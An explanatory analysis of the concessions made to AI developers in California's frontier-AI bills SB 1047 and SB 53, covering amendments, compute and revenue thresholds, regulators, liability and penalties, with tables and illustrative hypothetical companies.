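# The concessions made to AI developers in California's SB 1047 and SB 53

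## The two bills and how their texts changed

California's legislature has passed two bills aimed at catastrophes that the most advanced AI might cause or help to cause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 (the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act) in September 2024. He signed SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

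Both bills lost provisions as they moved through the legislature, mostly ones that AI developers or their trade groups disliked. Developers avoided a dedicated state regulator, mandatory outside audits, and penalties scaled to the cost of their models. Supporters got a law, SB 53, with what the Office of Senator Scott Wiener called the nation's first transparency requirements for AI safety plans, and the public backing of one leading developer, Anthropic. Critics think the bills lost the provisions with real force. Defenders answer that the governor had already vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. How much was lost also depends on which of the many versions of the text is used as the starting point.

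### Frontier models and training compute

A large AI model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, using a huge body of text, images or other data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Both bills came to set their training compute threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as networked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets its default threshold for "systemic risk" ten times lower, at 10^25.

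SB 53 as signed defines a frontier model as a foundation model above the training-compute threshold. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general-purpose output, and adaptable to a wide range of uses. SB 1047 used the term "covered model" and also required a training cost above $100 million.

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, explains the reasoning for a threshold measured in operations. It says that progress in AI has come mostly from spending more resources on training, so the models at the frontier are generally the ones that took the most compute. This measure will become less reliable as training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous model may then need less compute. Each bill therefore gave a state body the job of revisiting the threshold.

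### How a California bill becomes law

A member introduces a bill in the 40-seat Senate or the 80-seat Assembly. A rules committee sends it to one or more policy committees, which hear witnesses and then pass the bill, amend it or stop it. If the bill would cost the state money, it goes next to the chamber's Appropriations Committee, which puts expensive bills on a holding list called the suspense file. The committee goes through the whole list in a single sitting, releasing some bills, often with amendments, and blocking the rest with little or no debate. Bills that get through committee go to a vote of the whole chamber. The second chamber then repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the first chamber must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor for signature or veto.

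SB 53 went onto the suspense file once in each chamber. Its costs were small for a state budget. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 53* (2025), cited an estimate by the state's Department of Justice of about $2 million a year for eight staff.

In practice, most amendments need the consent of the bill's author, and an author who refuses the changes a committee wants risks losing the committee's vote. The text can change up to the last days of the session, so the bill a committee approved in July may differ a good deal from the one the governor receives.

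### The parties

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. In California a bill also has "sponsors", outside organisations that help draft and campaign for it. Two groups sponsored both bills: Encode, a youth-founded AI advocacy group known in 2024 as Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit, joined them for SB 1047. The Secure AI Project, which promotes AI safety legislation, replaced it for SB 53.

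Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, matters most among the developers because it asked for changes to SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53. The other large Californian developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and Meta, which has released models for anyone to download. None of these three is on the committee's September 2025 list of registered supporters and opponents. The registered opponents were trade groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association registered as "oppose unless amended", which amounts to an offer to negotiate.

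### SB 1047, from spring to veto

The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times in 2024. The heading of the 3 July text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists the first eight amendments. Early drafts would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, within the Department of Technology. By June, the bill instead placed the division in the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models.

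The June text shows most fully what the bill's supporters wanted. A developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model and build in the ability to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. In *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that assessing such risks, and barring release only in extreme cases, was the "bare minimum" Californians should expect. At that hearing, the committee toughened the bill by removing an exemption for models that a developer judged low-risk and adding outside audits from 2028.

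The concessions came on 15 August, as the bill left the Assembly's suspense file. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division after stakeholders complained of excessive institutional overhead. He also brought the rules on court orders closer to existing California law and removed the express mention of shutdown and deletion as remedies. Other amendments, covered in later sections, narrowed what the state could do before any harm occurred. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the printed amendments to 19 August and one more round to 22 August.

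SB 1047 still provided for a regulator after the August amendments. They kept the Board of Frontier Models, which would have worked with the Government Operations Agency to issue guidance, set auditing standards and update the definition of a covered model. They also kept outside audits. The Assembly passed this version on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost without enough evidence about where the risks were.

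### The governor's working group

In his veto message, Newsom accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he set up a group of experts to advise on what it should do instead. Three people led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They took public comments on a draft in March 2025 and published the final report on 17 June.

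The report recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that they report serious incidents to government, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It also called for assessment by outsiders, arguing that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology's risks. The report did not endorse any bill, but because the governor had commissioned it, it was the closest thing to a statement of what he might sign. Wiener presented SB 53 as putting the recommendations into law, the Assembly committee cited them when it added audits, and the trade groups cited them when they asked for changes.

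### SB 53, from one sentence to a statute

SB 53 began as a placeholder. The text of 7 January 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has one operative sentence, which declares an intent to pass safeguards for frontier models and to build the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on the working group's findings. That spring the bill consisted of two provisions, protection for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Wiener almost certainly added both in his amendments of 27 February. Both are in the text of 5 March, which AGORA summarised in *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), and LegiScan's dated history of the bill, *CA SB53* (2025), lists no other amendments before that date.

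SB 53 stayed that small for the next four months. In *SB 53* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee reported no timely opposition to the 27 March text, and the full Senate passed the bill on 28 May with no votes against.

The working group's final report came out three weeks later, and on 8 July Wiener added the transparency rules to the bill. Large developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol, a report with each new model, and their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used only internally. They would also have to tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Attorney General could fine violators, though the bill left the amount blank, and from 2027 could redefine by regulation which developers the law covered.

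Eight days later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked for more requirements, and Wiener agreed. Its July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the additions, including annual outside audits from 2030, penalties in three tiers, and a duty to state whether the developer could promptly shut its models down. The committee lowered the threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It also eased the bill by adding a revenue test of $100 million a year, which spared smaller companies, and a 30-day period for correcting the least serious violations. The text of 17 July, which carried these changes, was the most demanding version of SB 53.

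The cuts came in two rounds. The Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill from its suspense file on 29 August with amendments, which went into print on 2 September. In the California Legislature's analysis of that text, *SB 53* (2025), the revenue test has risen to $500 million and audits are no longer listed as a requirement. The Attorney General still receives incident reports and can change the bill's scope. Much of the analysis repeats July's wording, so it is only a rough guide to the bill's exact text that week, but it suggests that the audit requirement was removed in this first round.

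The second round of changes came on 5 September, on the Assembly floor. The safety and security protocol became the frontier AI framework. Incident reports would now go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Yearly advice from the Department of Technology to the legislature replaced the power to redraw the law's scope. By this point the top penalty had also fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors had lost their whistleblower protection. According to the committee's September analysis, more than a dozen such changes had been made since July to "address opposition concerns".

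The bill had changed so much that it had to go back to the committee. In CalMatters' transcript of the 11 September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explains this and allows each side two witnesses, with two minutes apiece. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill the next day, and the Senate agreed to the changes on 13 September, this time with eight votes against. Newsom signed the 5 September text on 29 September without further amendment.

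### Which text to count from

The table compares the signed law with four earlier texts.

| | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, January 2025 | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53, 17 July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes, with a duty to prevent harm | No | No | Yes, published | Yes, published |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No | From 2030 | No |
| Who can change the scope | Board of Frontier Models | No one | No one | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
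| Highest state penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for a repeat | None | None | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, including contractors | Yes, for certain employees |
| Plan for CalCompute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Compared with the first column, SB 53 is a retreat, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it a "pared-down successor". That comparison fairly reflects how far supporters' ambitions fell, but it is a poor measure of what they conceded in 2025, because the governor had already vetoed SB 1047 and they no longer had it to give up.

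Using the January or March 2025 text as the baseline gives the opposite answer, because every duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident was added later. But the January text was a one-sentence placeholder that referred to a report still to come. The sponsors had backed a far larger bill the year before, so it would be odd to treat the placeholder as the most they hoped for.

That leaves July, the natural starting point for measuring what developers won during the final negotiation. But several of the provisions cut in September were very new. Outside audits had been in SB 53 for less than seven weeks, and the Attorney General's power over scope for about two months. Legislators sometimes add provisions to have something to concede, and an audit requirement that would not take effect until 2030 was easy to give up.

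There are two reasons to doubt that the July additions were mere bargaining chips. First, the committee that asked for the audits argued for them at length, called them essential to the bill's purpose, and pointed out that New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, which included them. Second, SB 1047 had contained audits, a public body able to update the scope, and penalties in the millions when the legislature passed it (see the first column of the table). The July 2025 additions brought these back in weaker form, and in September supporters lost them for the second time in a year.

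The $100 million revenue test in the July text had no counterpart in SB 1047, which applied according to the cost of the model, regardless of the company's size. Raising the figure to $500 million therefore widened an exemption that was only weeks old. Another change made the bill stricter. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish their safety plans. By 2 September it also required them to comply with those plans, and the signed law lets the Attorney General seek a fine from a large developer that does not.

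## Who regulates and which developers are covered

SB 53 divides oversight of frontier AI among several state bodies. The Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports, the Attorney General can sue, and the Department of Technology gives advice. SB 1047 would have given much more of the work to one specialist office, the Frontier Model Division.

### What the Division would have done

The 3 July 2024 text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gave the Division twelve duties. Each year the chief technology officer of every developer, or someone more senior, would certify under penalty of perjury that the company was complying with the law. The Division would review these certifications and publish a summary of its findings. It would also issue guidance, which developers would only have to consider,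 on how to prevent unreasonable risks and how auditors should work. From 2027 it would update the amount of training compute that brought a model under the law through regulations, which are as binding as statutes.

The Division's smaller duties included advising the Attorney General on possible violations, describing the kinds of AI incident that might justify a state of emergency, and proposing model jury instructions for lawsuits under the act. It could have charged developers fees to cover its costs, but it would not have licensed models.

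In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's version of SB 1047 had the Division accredit auditors, and from 2028 no developer could have released a covered model without a certificate from one of them. By 3 July the bill had reduced the accreditation power to guidance on good auditing. The committee explained in its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), that it had placed the Board of Frontier Models above the Division because an office that could decide both whom the law covered and how strictly it applied needed supervision. The committee wanted academia, industry and open-source developers to have a seat each on the Board.

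### The argument over a new agency

The committee argued for a regulator mainly because a fixed threshold would quickly go out of date. In mid-2024, the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Better data and designs might one day make a model of that smaller size dangerous. Models above the threshold might also prove harmless, in which case the state would waste effort on them. The committee wanted the Division to raise or lower the threshold as evidence came in.

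In a support-if-amended letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) argued against the Division and promised to back the bill if the legislature made all the changes the letter listed. Anthropic called the Division's proposed mandate broad yet vague. The Division would set standards in a fast-moving technical field with no established best practices, and it would have no first-hand experience of building frontier models. With so much latitude, it might harm start-ups and independent developers as well as large companies. Anthropic also cited its own safety policy, which was less than a year old. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, but the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Since the company was still working out what its own policy meant, a state office could easily require the wrong things.

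That is a good argument against detailed state rules on safety practice, but a weaker one against a power to change a compute threshold, which takes less knowledge of how to make a model safe. The bill also required the Division to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards when changing the threshold. Hiring could have remedied some of the inexperience, and the fees would have helped pay for it.

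Anthropic accepted that the threshold should be adjustable, and proposed letting the Government Operations Agency, an existing body that contains the Department of Technology, change it after public notice and comment. But the agency could only have raised the threshold, narrowing the law further. It could have exempted large models that turned out to be harmless, but could not have extended the law to smaller ones that turned out to be dangerous.

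### What survived in August 2024

Wiener removed the Division from the bill three weeks later. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the Division's three most important responsibilities had moved to the Government Operations Agency. The table tracks the main powers from those amendments to SB 53.

| Power | SB 1047, 3 July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
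|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving yearly statements of compliance | Division, which also publishes a summary | Attorney General | No such statements |
| Guidance on preventing unreasonable risk | Division | Government Operations Agency, with board approval | No one |
| Changing the compute threshold | Division, by regulation | Government Operations Agency, by regulation, with board approval | Legislature |
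| Standards for auditors | Division, as guidance | Government Operations Agency, as binding regulation, with board approval | No audits |
| Charging fees to pay for the work | Division | No one | No one |

The remaining powers were substantial, and the power over auditors had grown. Auditors would have had to follow the agency's regulations, whereas the Division could only have advised them. The instruction on thresholds was also slightly broader. The Division was to target models posing the "greatest risk" of critical harm, while the version the California Legislature passed told the agency to cover those posing "significant risk".

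The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine, and it had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they could take effect. The new seats included experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One seat still belonged to the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, so employees of the frontier developers could hardly have filled it.

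The August amendments abolished the Division but kept most of its rulemaking. The main losses were the fees, without which the work would have depended on the ordinary state budget, and a dedicated staff to read developers' filings and advise the Attorney General. Anthropic got less than it had asked for, because the agency could have lowered the compute threshold as well as raised it, and the state would still have issued safety guidance and binding rules for auditors.

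### SB 53 and the power to update the law

SB 53 never had a board, and its July 2025 text let the Attorney General change which developers it covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes this power, which was broader in one way than the Government Operations Agency's power under SB 1047. The agency could have changed only the amount of compute, while the Attorney General could have used measures other than compute, such as a model's capabilities.

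The Attorney General could add developers to the definition only if they were well-resourced and at the frontier. If poorer companies or those well behind the frontier came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report this to the legislature with a proposal and could not regulate them without a new law.

On 5 September, a yearly report of recommendations from the Department of Technology replaced this power. According to the September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the department may suggest measures other than compute and revenue. A recommendation takes effect only if the Legislature passes a bill adopting it and the governor signs that bill, which the trade groups that opposed SB 53 can also oppose.

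At the hearing on 11 September, which CalMatters transcribed, Wiener said the changes followed intensive work with stakeholders, including the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode also described a negotiation with stakeholders and the administration. Neither said who had wanted the Attorney General's power removed.

If the administration was responsible, the change seems inconsistent with the governor's veto message, which said that any effective framework must "keep pace with the technology itself". His working group went further, recommending mechanisms for replacing the metrics as well as updating the numbers. A yearly report arguably counts as such a mechanism, but it is slow. The July arrangement was open to a reasonable objection, because the official who sued developers would also have decided which of them the law covered. An independent board would have met that objection,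 but SB 53 did not include one.

The complaint about inexperience applies at least as well to the Department of Technology, which now gives the advice. Its main job is to approve and oversee the state's own information technology projects, whereas the board in SB 1047 would have had seats for specialists in AI safety and weapons.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few days after the Attorney General's updating power was removed from the bill, even though its statement said regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology develops. That position does not flatly contradict its 2024 letter, which objected chiefly to the state prescribing safety practices. But it is broader than the only updating power Anthropic proposed in 2024, which could narrow the law.

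SB 53 leaves one rulemaking power with a state agency, the Office of Emergency Services, which may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as an acceptable alternative if they are at least as strict as SB 53. The law also stops cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. So unless the federal government acts, only the legislature can change which companies the law covers.

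### Compute and cost

To be covered by SB 1047, a model had to meet a $100 million training-cost threshold as well as the compute threshold. Developers were to calculate the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. No agency could change the dollar figure, which would have risen only with inflation, starting in 2026.

This cost test would have narrowed the law as computing got cheaper. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the price halves, a model trained with that many operations costs $50 million and is no longer covered, and the law applies only to models above 2×10^26 operations. Lowering the compute threshold would not have restored coverage of the smaller models, because they would still have failed the cost test. The committee saw the problem in June 2024 and accepted that only new legislation could fix it.

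SB 53 has no cost test, so cheaper computing does not weaken its threshold, but more efficient training does. As training runs grow, however, more models cross the threshold. In September 2025 the committee cited a projection that by 2026 some models would use about 100 times as much compute as those of 2023.

### Fine-tuning

Many companies and researchers fine-tune models, which means they take a model that someone else has trained and released and train it further on their own data. A law on developers has to settle when the person fine-tuning a model becomes responsible for the result. In July 2024, SB 1047 set the threshold at 3×10^25 operations of fine-tuning. Below that, the original developer remained responsible for the modified model.

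The committee doubted that any developer could carry so much responsibility. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was trained on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one part in 65 million of that training data, could start to change a model's behaviour. The bill's fine-tuning threshold, however, was almost a third of the compute needed for a covered model. The committee therefore wanted the regulator to be able to change this threshold too.

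Under the August amendments, nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would count as a developer, and no agency could change that figure. Anthropic had asked for a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Wiener adopted only the $10 million figure. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's threshold would have been $100 million.

The $10 million floor would have had little effect at first. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3×10^25 cost $30 million, so anyone who reached the compute threshold would already have spent three times the floor. The floor instead limited how far the agency could lower that threshold. At the same price, it could not have extended the law to anyone who fine-tuned with less than 10^25 operations. That gave academics and small companies working on open models a firm assurance that low-budget fine-tuning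 would not be covered, but it also left the original developer responsible for the small, dangerous modifications that worried the committee.

SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards a model's total compute, but it defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. On the plain wording, a company that builds on someone else's open model is not covered until its own training passes that figure, which is more than three times SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold.

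### Revenue

The Assembly committee took its first revenue threshold for SB 53, $100 million a year, from a transparency framework Anthropic published on 7 July 2025. The final threshold is $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid it by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

Frontier developers below the threshold now have lighter duties. With each new model, they must publish a short report listing details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. They must also report critical safety incidents and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers have to write and follow a frontier AI framework or publish summaries of their risk assessments.

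This was a large concession to companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but it added requirements for those below $100 million, which the July text had exempted entirely. Billen counted these added requirements among the achievements of the final negotiation.

At the September hearing Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked whether dangerous actors might fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. Wiener replied that the state should not ask as much of start-ups as of Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that every developer of a very large model would still have some obligations. His answer is less convincing for well-funded companies with little revenue, since a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold much.

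### Two invented developers

Alder and Birch are imaginary companies. Alder has revenue of $300 million and has trained a model with 2×10^26 operations. Birch has revenue of $20 billion. Its largest training run used 8×10^25 operations, but efficient methods made the resulting model as capable as Alder's. At the rate assumed earlier, $100 million per 10^26 operations, Alder's compute cost $200 million and Birch's cost $80 million.

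| Text | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed | All duties, including a safety plan, a means of shutdown and yearly audits | None |
| SB 53, 17 July 2025 | All duties, including a published safety plan and, from 2030, audits | None, unless the Attorney General changes the definition |
| SB 53 as signed | Short report with each new model, and incident reports | None, unless the legislature changes the definition |

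The higher revenue threshold exempts Alder from publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk or saying how it tested for such risk, even though its model is twice the size at which the law treats a model as frontier. The full duties will apply to Alder in the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

No version covers Birch at the outset, but they differ in who could change that. Under SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but Birch's $80 million would still have failed the cost test. Of the three versions, only the July 2025 text could have brought Birch in without a new law. It would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer, and a definition based on capability could have included Birch, which is rich and at the frontier. The September cut removed this way of covering Birch, which SB 1047 had never offered.

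Another September change narrowed which of a company's models are covered. The July text applied to all the foundation models of a company that had trained at least one with more than 10^26 operations, and the company had to explain any omissions from its safety plan. The signed law covers only the models that are themselves above that threshold. If Birch had also trained such a model, it would have to publish a framework for that model but not for its smaller, equally capable one.

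## Liability, enforcement before harm, and penalties

The Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047 and now enforces SB 53, but the grounds for a lawsuit differ. SB 1047 would have allowed the state to sue a developer that took too little care to prevent a catastrophe. SB 53 lets the state seek a fine from a large developer that fails to publish or follow its safety plan, fails to report a critical safety incident, or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but SB 53 sets no fine for breaking them.

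### Legal background

Someone who sues over an accident usually has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the harm. The duty is normally to take reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible person would take in the same position. These rules are part of tort law, most of which judges have developed case by case. The usual remedy is damages, which compensate the victim.

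A civil penalty is a fine that a court orders in a non-criminal case and that is paid to the state. A legislature can authorize one for conduct that has hurt nobody, such as failing to file a document. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a court can punish anyone who disobeys.

A state can enforce safety rules before anyone is harmed, as when a health inspector closes a filthy kitchen, or rely on liability afterward, as when a diner sues over food poisoning. Acting early makes the most sense when the harm would be irreversible or too large for the company to pay for. The main argument against it is that the state may require the wrong precautions, especially in a field where nobody yet knows which ones work.

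### The August 2024 changes

The July 2024 version of SB 1047 required a safety plan with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic complained that the state could seek large penalties from a developer even if nothing had gone wrong. Wiener's amendments of 15 August changed the standard and the remedies.

The new standard was "reasonable care", which would have had courts judge how the developer had behaved. Under the old wording, they would have judged how confident the developer could be about the outcome. A developer that had run every test known to the field could still have lost if those tests were too crude to support much confidence. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that models can behave unexpectedly, that developers cannot foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in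 tort law.

The bill kept one rule with stricter wording. It barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from listed causes, or comparably grave harm. The text that the California Legislature passed made no exception for developers that had been careful, though a court might still have considered the available precautions when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable.

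The amendments also required courts judging a developer's care to consider the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Courts also had to consider how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. A developer could have cited a thorough plan in its defence, and the state could have compared a thin one with those of rivals. None of these factors was conclusive, so a court could still have found a company careless even if the whole industry's plans were poor.

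Civil penalties became harder to obtain. As passed, SB 1047 allowed the main penalty only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The harm didn't have to be catastrophic, and a single injury caused by a violation would have been enough. But a developer that never published a safety plan would not have faced this penalty until that violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Wiener gave developers more here than Anthropic had requested, since the company was willing to let the state enforce the duty to publish and implement a plan before any harm occurred.

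Courts could still issue injunctions before any harm occurred, but the *Overview* notes that California law requires a threat of irreparable injury. The bill no longer named shutdown or deletion as remedies, but the final text allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" and any other relief the court considered appropriate. A judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown in an extreme case. Anthropic had suggested an alternative to deletion, the most extreme remedy, in which a developer would keep a minimal number of copies of a model's weights under tight security.

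SB 1047 would originally have required a senior officer to sign a yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury, so an officer who knowingly signed a false one would have risked prison. As Anthropic had asked, the amendments replaced the certificate with a "statement of compliance" that was not signed under penalty of perjury. This reduced legal risk less than it might seem, because California's existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would still have applied.

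Another amendment dealt with causation. If a criminal modified a safe model and used it in an attack, the developer was responsible under the August text only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. The state would have lost its case if the criminal could have built an equally dangerous model without the developer's model.

The bill would also have made it harder for companies to escape liability through contracts or corporate structure. It would have voided any clause that shifted liability to customers in exchange for access to a model. A court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would have hindered efforts to recover money or obtain an injunction.

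### Anthropic's alternative

In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic argued that the state should mostly make companies pay for catastrophes they helped cause, rather than judge their precautions in advance. Companies whose models cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what it contained. Before any harm, the state could act against a company that had no plan, did not implement its plan or lied about it, or whose conduct created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, the developer would share liability if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if the catastrophe was an attack by someone else.

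Anthropic called this shared liability the core of its proposal. It argued that courts rightly do not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. An AI developer, however, can train its model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought it should have a duty to investigate dangerous uses and take reasonable measures against them. The company also thought that liability would make better use of developers' technical knowledge than state rules would. Developers who doubted catastrophic risk could decline to take precautions, but they would risk being held liable if they were wrong.

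But other people would bear much of the risk. A related weakness of liability is that a company cannot lose more than it has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society, so the company ought to take it. But if the company is worth only $200 billion, the precaution saves it just $2 billion in expected liability, and a company that cared only about money would skip it. Compulsory insurance or enforcement before harm could narrow the gap between the precaution's value to the company and its value to society.

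Anthropic opposed state standards because best practice did not yet exist, but its liability test would have required a court to compare a developer's plan with best practice. In its letter, the company argued that such practices would emerge as developers published and revised their plans. A court might therefore have had established practices to use by the time of a trial, though the earliest catastrophe would have been the hardest to judge.

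The August amendments adopted much of this proposal but kept more enforcement before harm than Anthropic wanted. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) welcomed the link between liability and the quality of a safety plan. But it worried that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred, a power it considered much narrower than the earlier ones but still open to overreach.

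Amodei also set out what any law on frontier AI should contain, starting with transparency. He warned that if a law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". He wanted harder incentives as well, and suggested stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators with a stake in preventing them, or regulation through insurance.

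### No liability for catastrophes in SB 53

SB 53 imposes no general duty to take reasonable care against a catastrophe and creates no new liability for causing one. The duties listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis concern plans, reports, honest statements and the treatment of employees. A large developer must describe how it approaches catastrophic risk, but the bill sets no standard for how well it must manage that risk.

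The table compares the bills with Anthropic's 2024 proposal.

| | Anthropic's proposal, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety plan | Company decides | Reasonable care | Company decides, within a list of topics |
| Fine for publishing no plan, before any harm | Yes | No, unless the risk is imminent | Yes, for large developers |
| State action against an imminent catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Only if a large developer has broken one of SB 53's duties |
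| Liability after a catastrophe tied to the plan's quality | Yes | Yes | No |

On liability, SB 53 requires less of developers than one leading developer had proposed a year earlier. SB 53 had never contained this liability, even in July, so Wiener did not trade it away in the September 2025 negotiations. Supporters lost it when the governor vetoed SB 1047, and his working group steered the next bill towards disclosure.

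SB 53 goes somewhat beyond transparency, because a large developer must comply with the plan it publishes. But a company that promises little can easily comply with its plan, which is close to the situation Amodei described in 2024. Promising more increases a company's legal risk, so the law may encourage companies to draft their plans cautiously.

Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law, and a developer's published plan may help them. A lawyer could use it to show a jury that the company recognised a danger and named a precaution but didn't take it. But without a statute like SB 1047, the court would have to decide how much responsibility a developer bears when a customer or criminal misuses its model. Anthropic had wanted the legislature to settle that question.

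### The penalties compared

SB 1047 would have capped its main penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for any later violation. If the computing power had cost $200 million, the caps would have been $20 million and $60 million.

SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million in the July 2025 version to $1 million per violation in the signed law. The July figure equalled SB 1047's lowest maximum for a first violation, which applied to a model that cost $100 million. For a $200 million model, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat. A company that barely qualifies as a large frontier developer under SB 53, with annual revenue just over $500 million, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

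Under SB 1047, auditors and operators of computing clusters would have faced smaller penalties than developers, up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for a group of related violations. SB 53 dropped the duties on both groups.

The bills also penalize different conduct. Both would cover an imaginary company, Cedar, with $5 billion in yearly revenue and a model that cost $200 million to train.

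| What happens | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar publishes no safety plan, and there is no harm or imminent danger | No penalty, but perhaps an injunction | Up to $1 million |
| Cedar breaches its duty of care, and its model damages another company's servers | Up to $20 million, or $60 million for a later violation | No penalty for the damage, but up to $1 million if Cedar broke its own plan |
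| Cedar follows a weak plan exactly, and its model contributes to 60 deaths | Up to $20 million if Cedar failed to take reasonable care, plus any damages | No penalty if its reports and public statements are in order |

SB 53 is the tougher law in the first case because it can penalize a developer for failing to disclose information even if no one has been hurt. This matters for a law meant to give the state early information. SB 1047 is much tougher in the other two cases, and the gap is wider than the difference in maximum fines because SB 1047 also let the Attorney General recover damages and, under California's general rules, punitive damages, which have no fixed dollar limit.

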